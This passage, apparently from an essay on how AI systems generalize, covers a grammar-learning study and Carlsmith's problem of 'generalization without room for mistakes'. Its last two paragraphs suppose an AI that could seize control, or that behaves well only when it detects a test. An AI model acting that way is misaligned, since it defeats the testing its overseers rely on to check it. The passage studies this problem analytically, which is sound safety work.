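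Developers can also include examples in the training data that distinguish between the rules. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) does this for grammar. A learner who has seen only "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark" can't tell whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun, but "the dog near the trees barks" shows that it agrees with its subject. In each of four languages, the researchers prepared two versions of Wikipedia text of equal length, one with sentences that favor rules based on sentence structure and one without, so that they could attribute differences between the resulting models to those sentences. This approach also depends on someone thinking of the rival rule.

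Developers can't give a powerful AI a real opportunity to seize control just to find out whether it would refuse. They can only study it where a bad choice would do little harm, and then rely on it to behave the same way where a bad choice would be a disaster. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Kripke's skeptic puts the threshold just beyond the sums the speaker has done, whereas here the cases go untested because testing them would be too dangerous.

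Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about what developers can learn from safe cases. They can test an AI in far more situations than any psychologist could try on a person, change one detail at a time and look for patterns that hold throughout. But if the AI can distinguish a test from a real opportunity, its good behavior in tests fits two rules, "behave well" and "behave well during tests". More tests of the same kind won't show which rule it follows. Developers would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real opportunities, or examine the AI's internals for signs that it treats tests differently.
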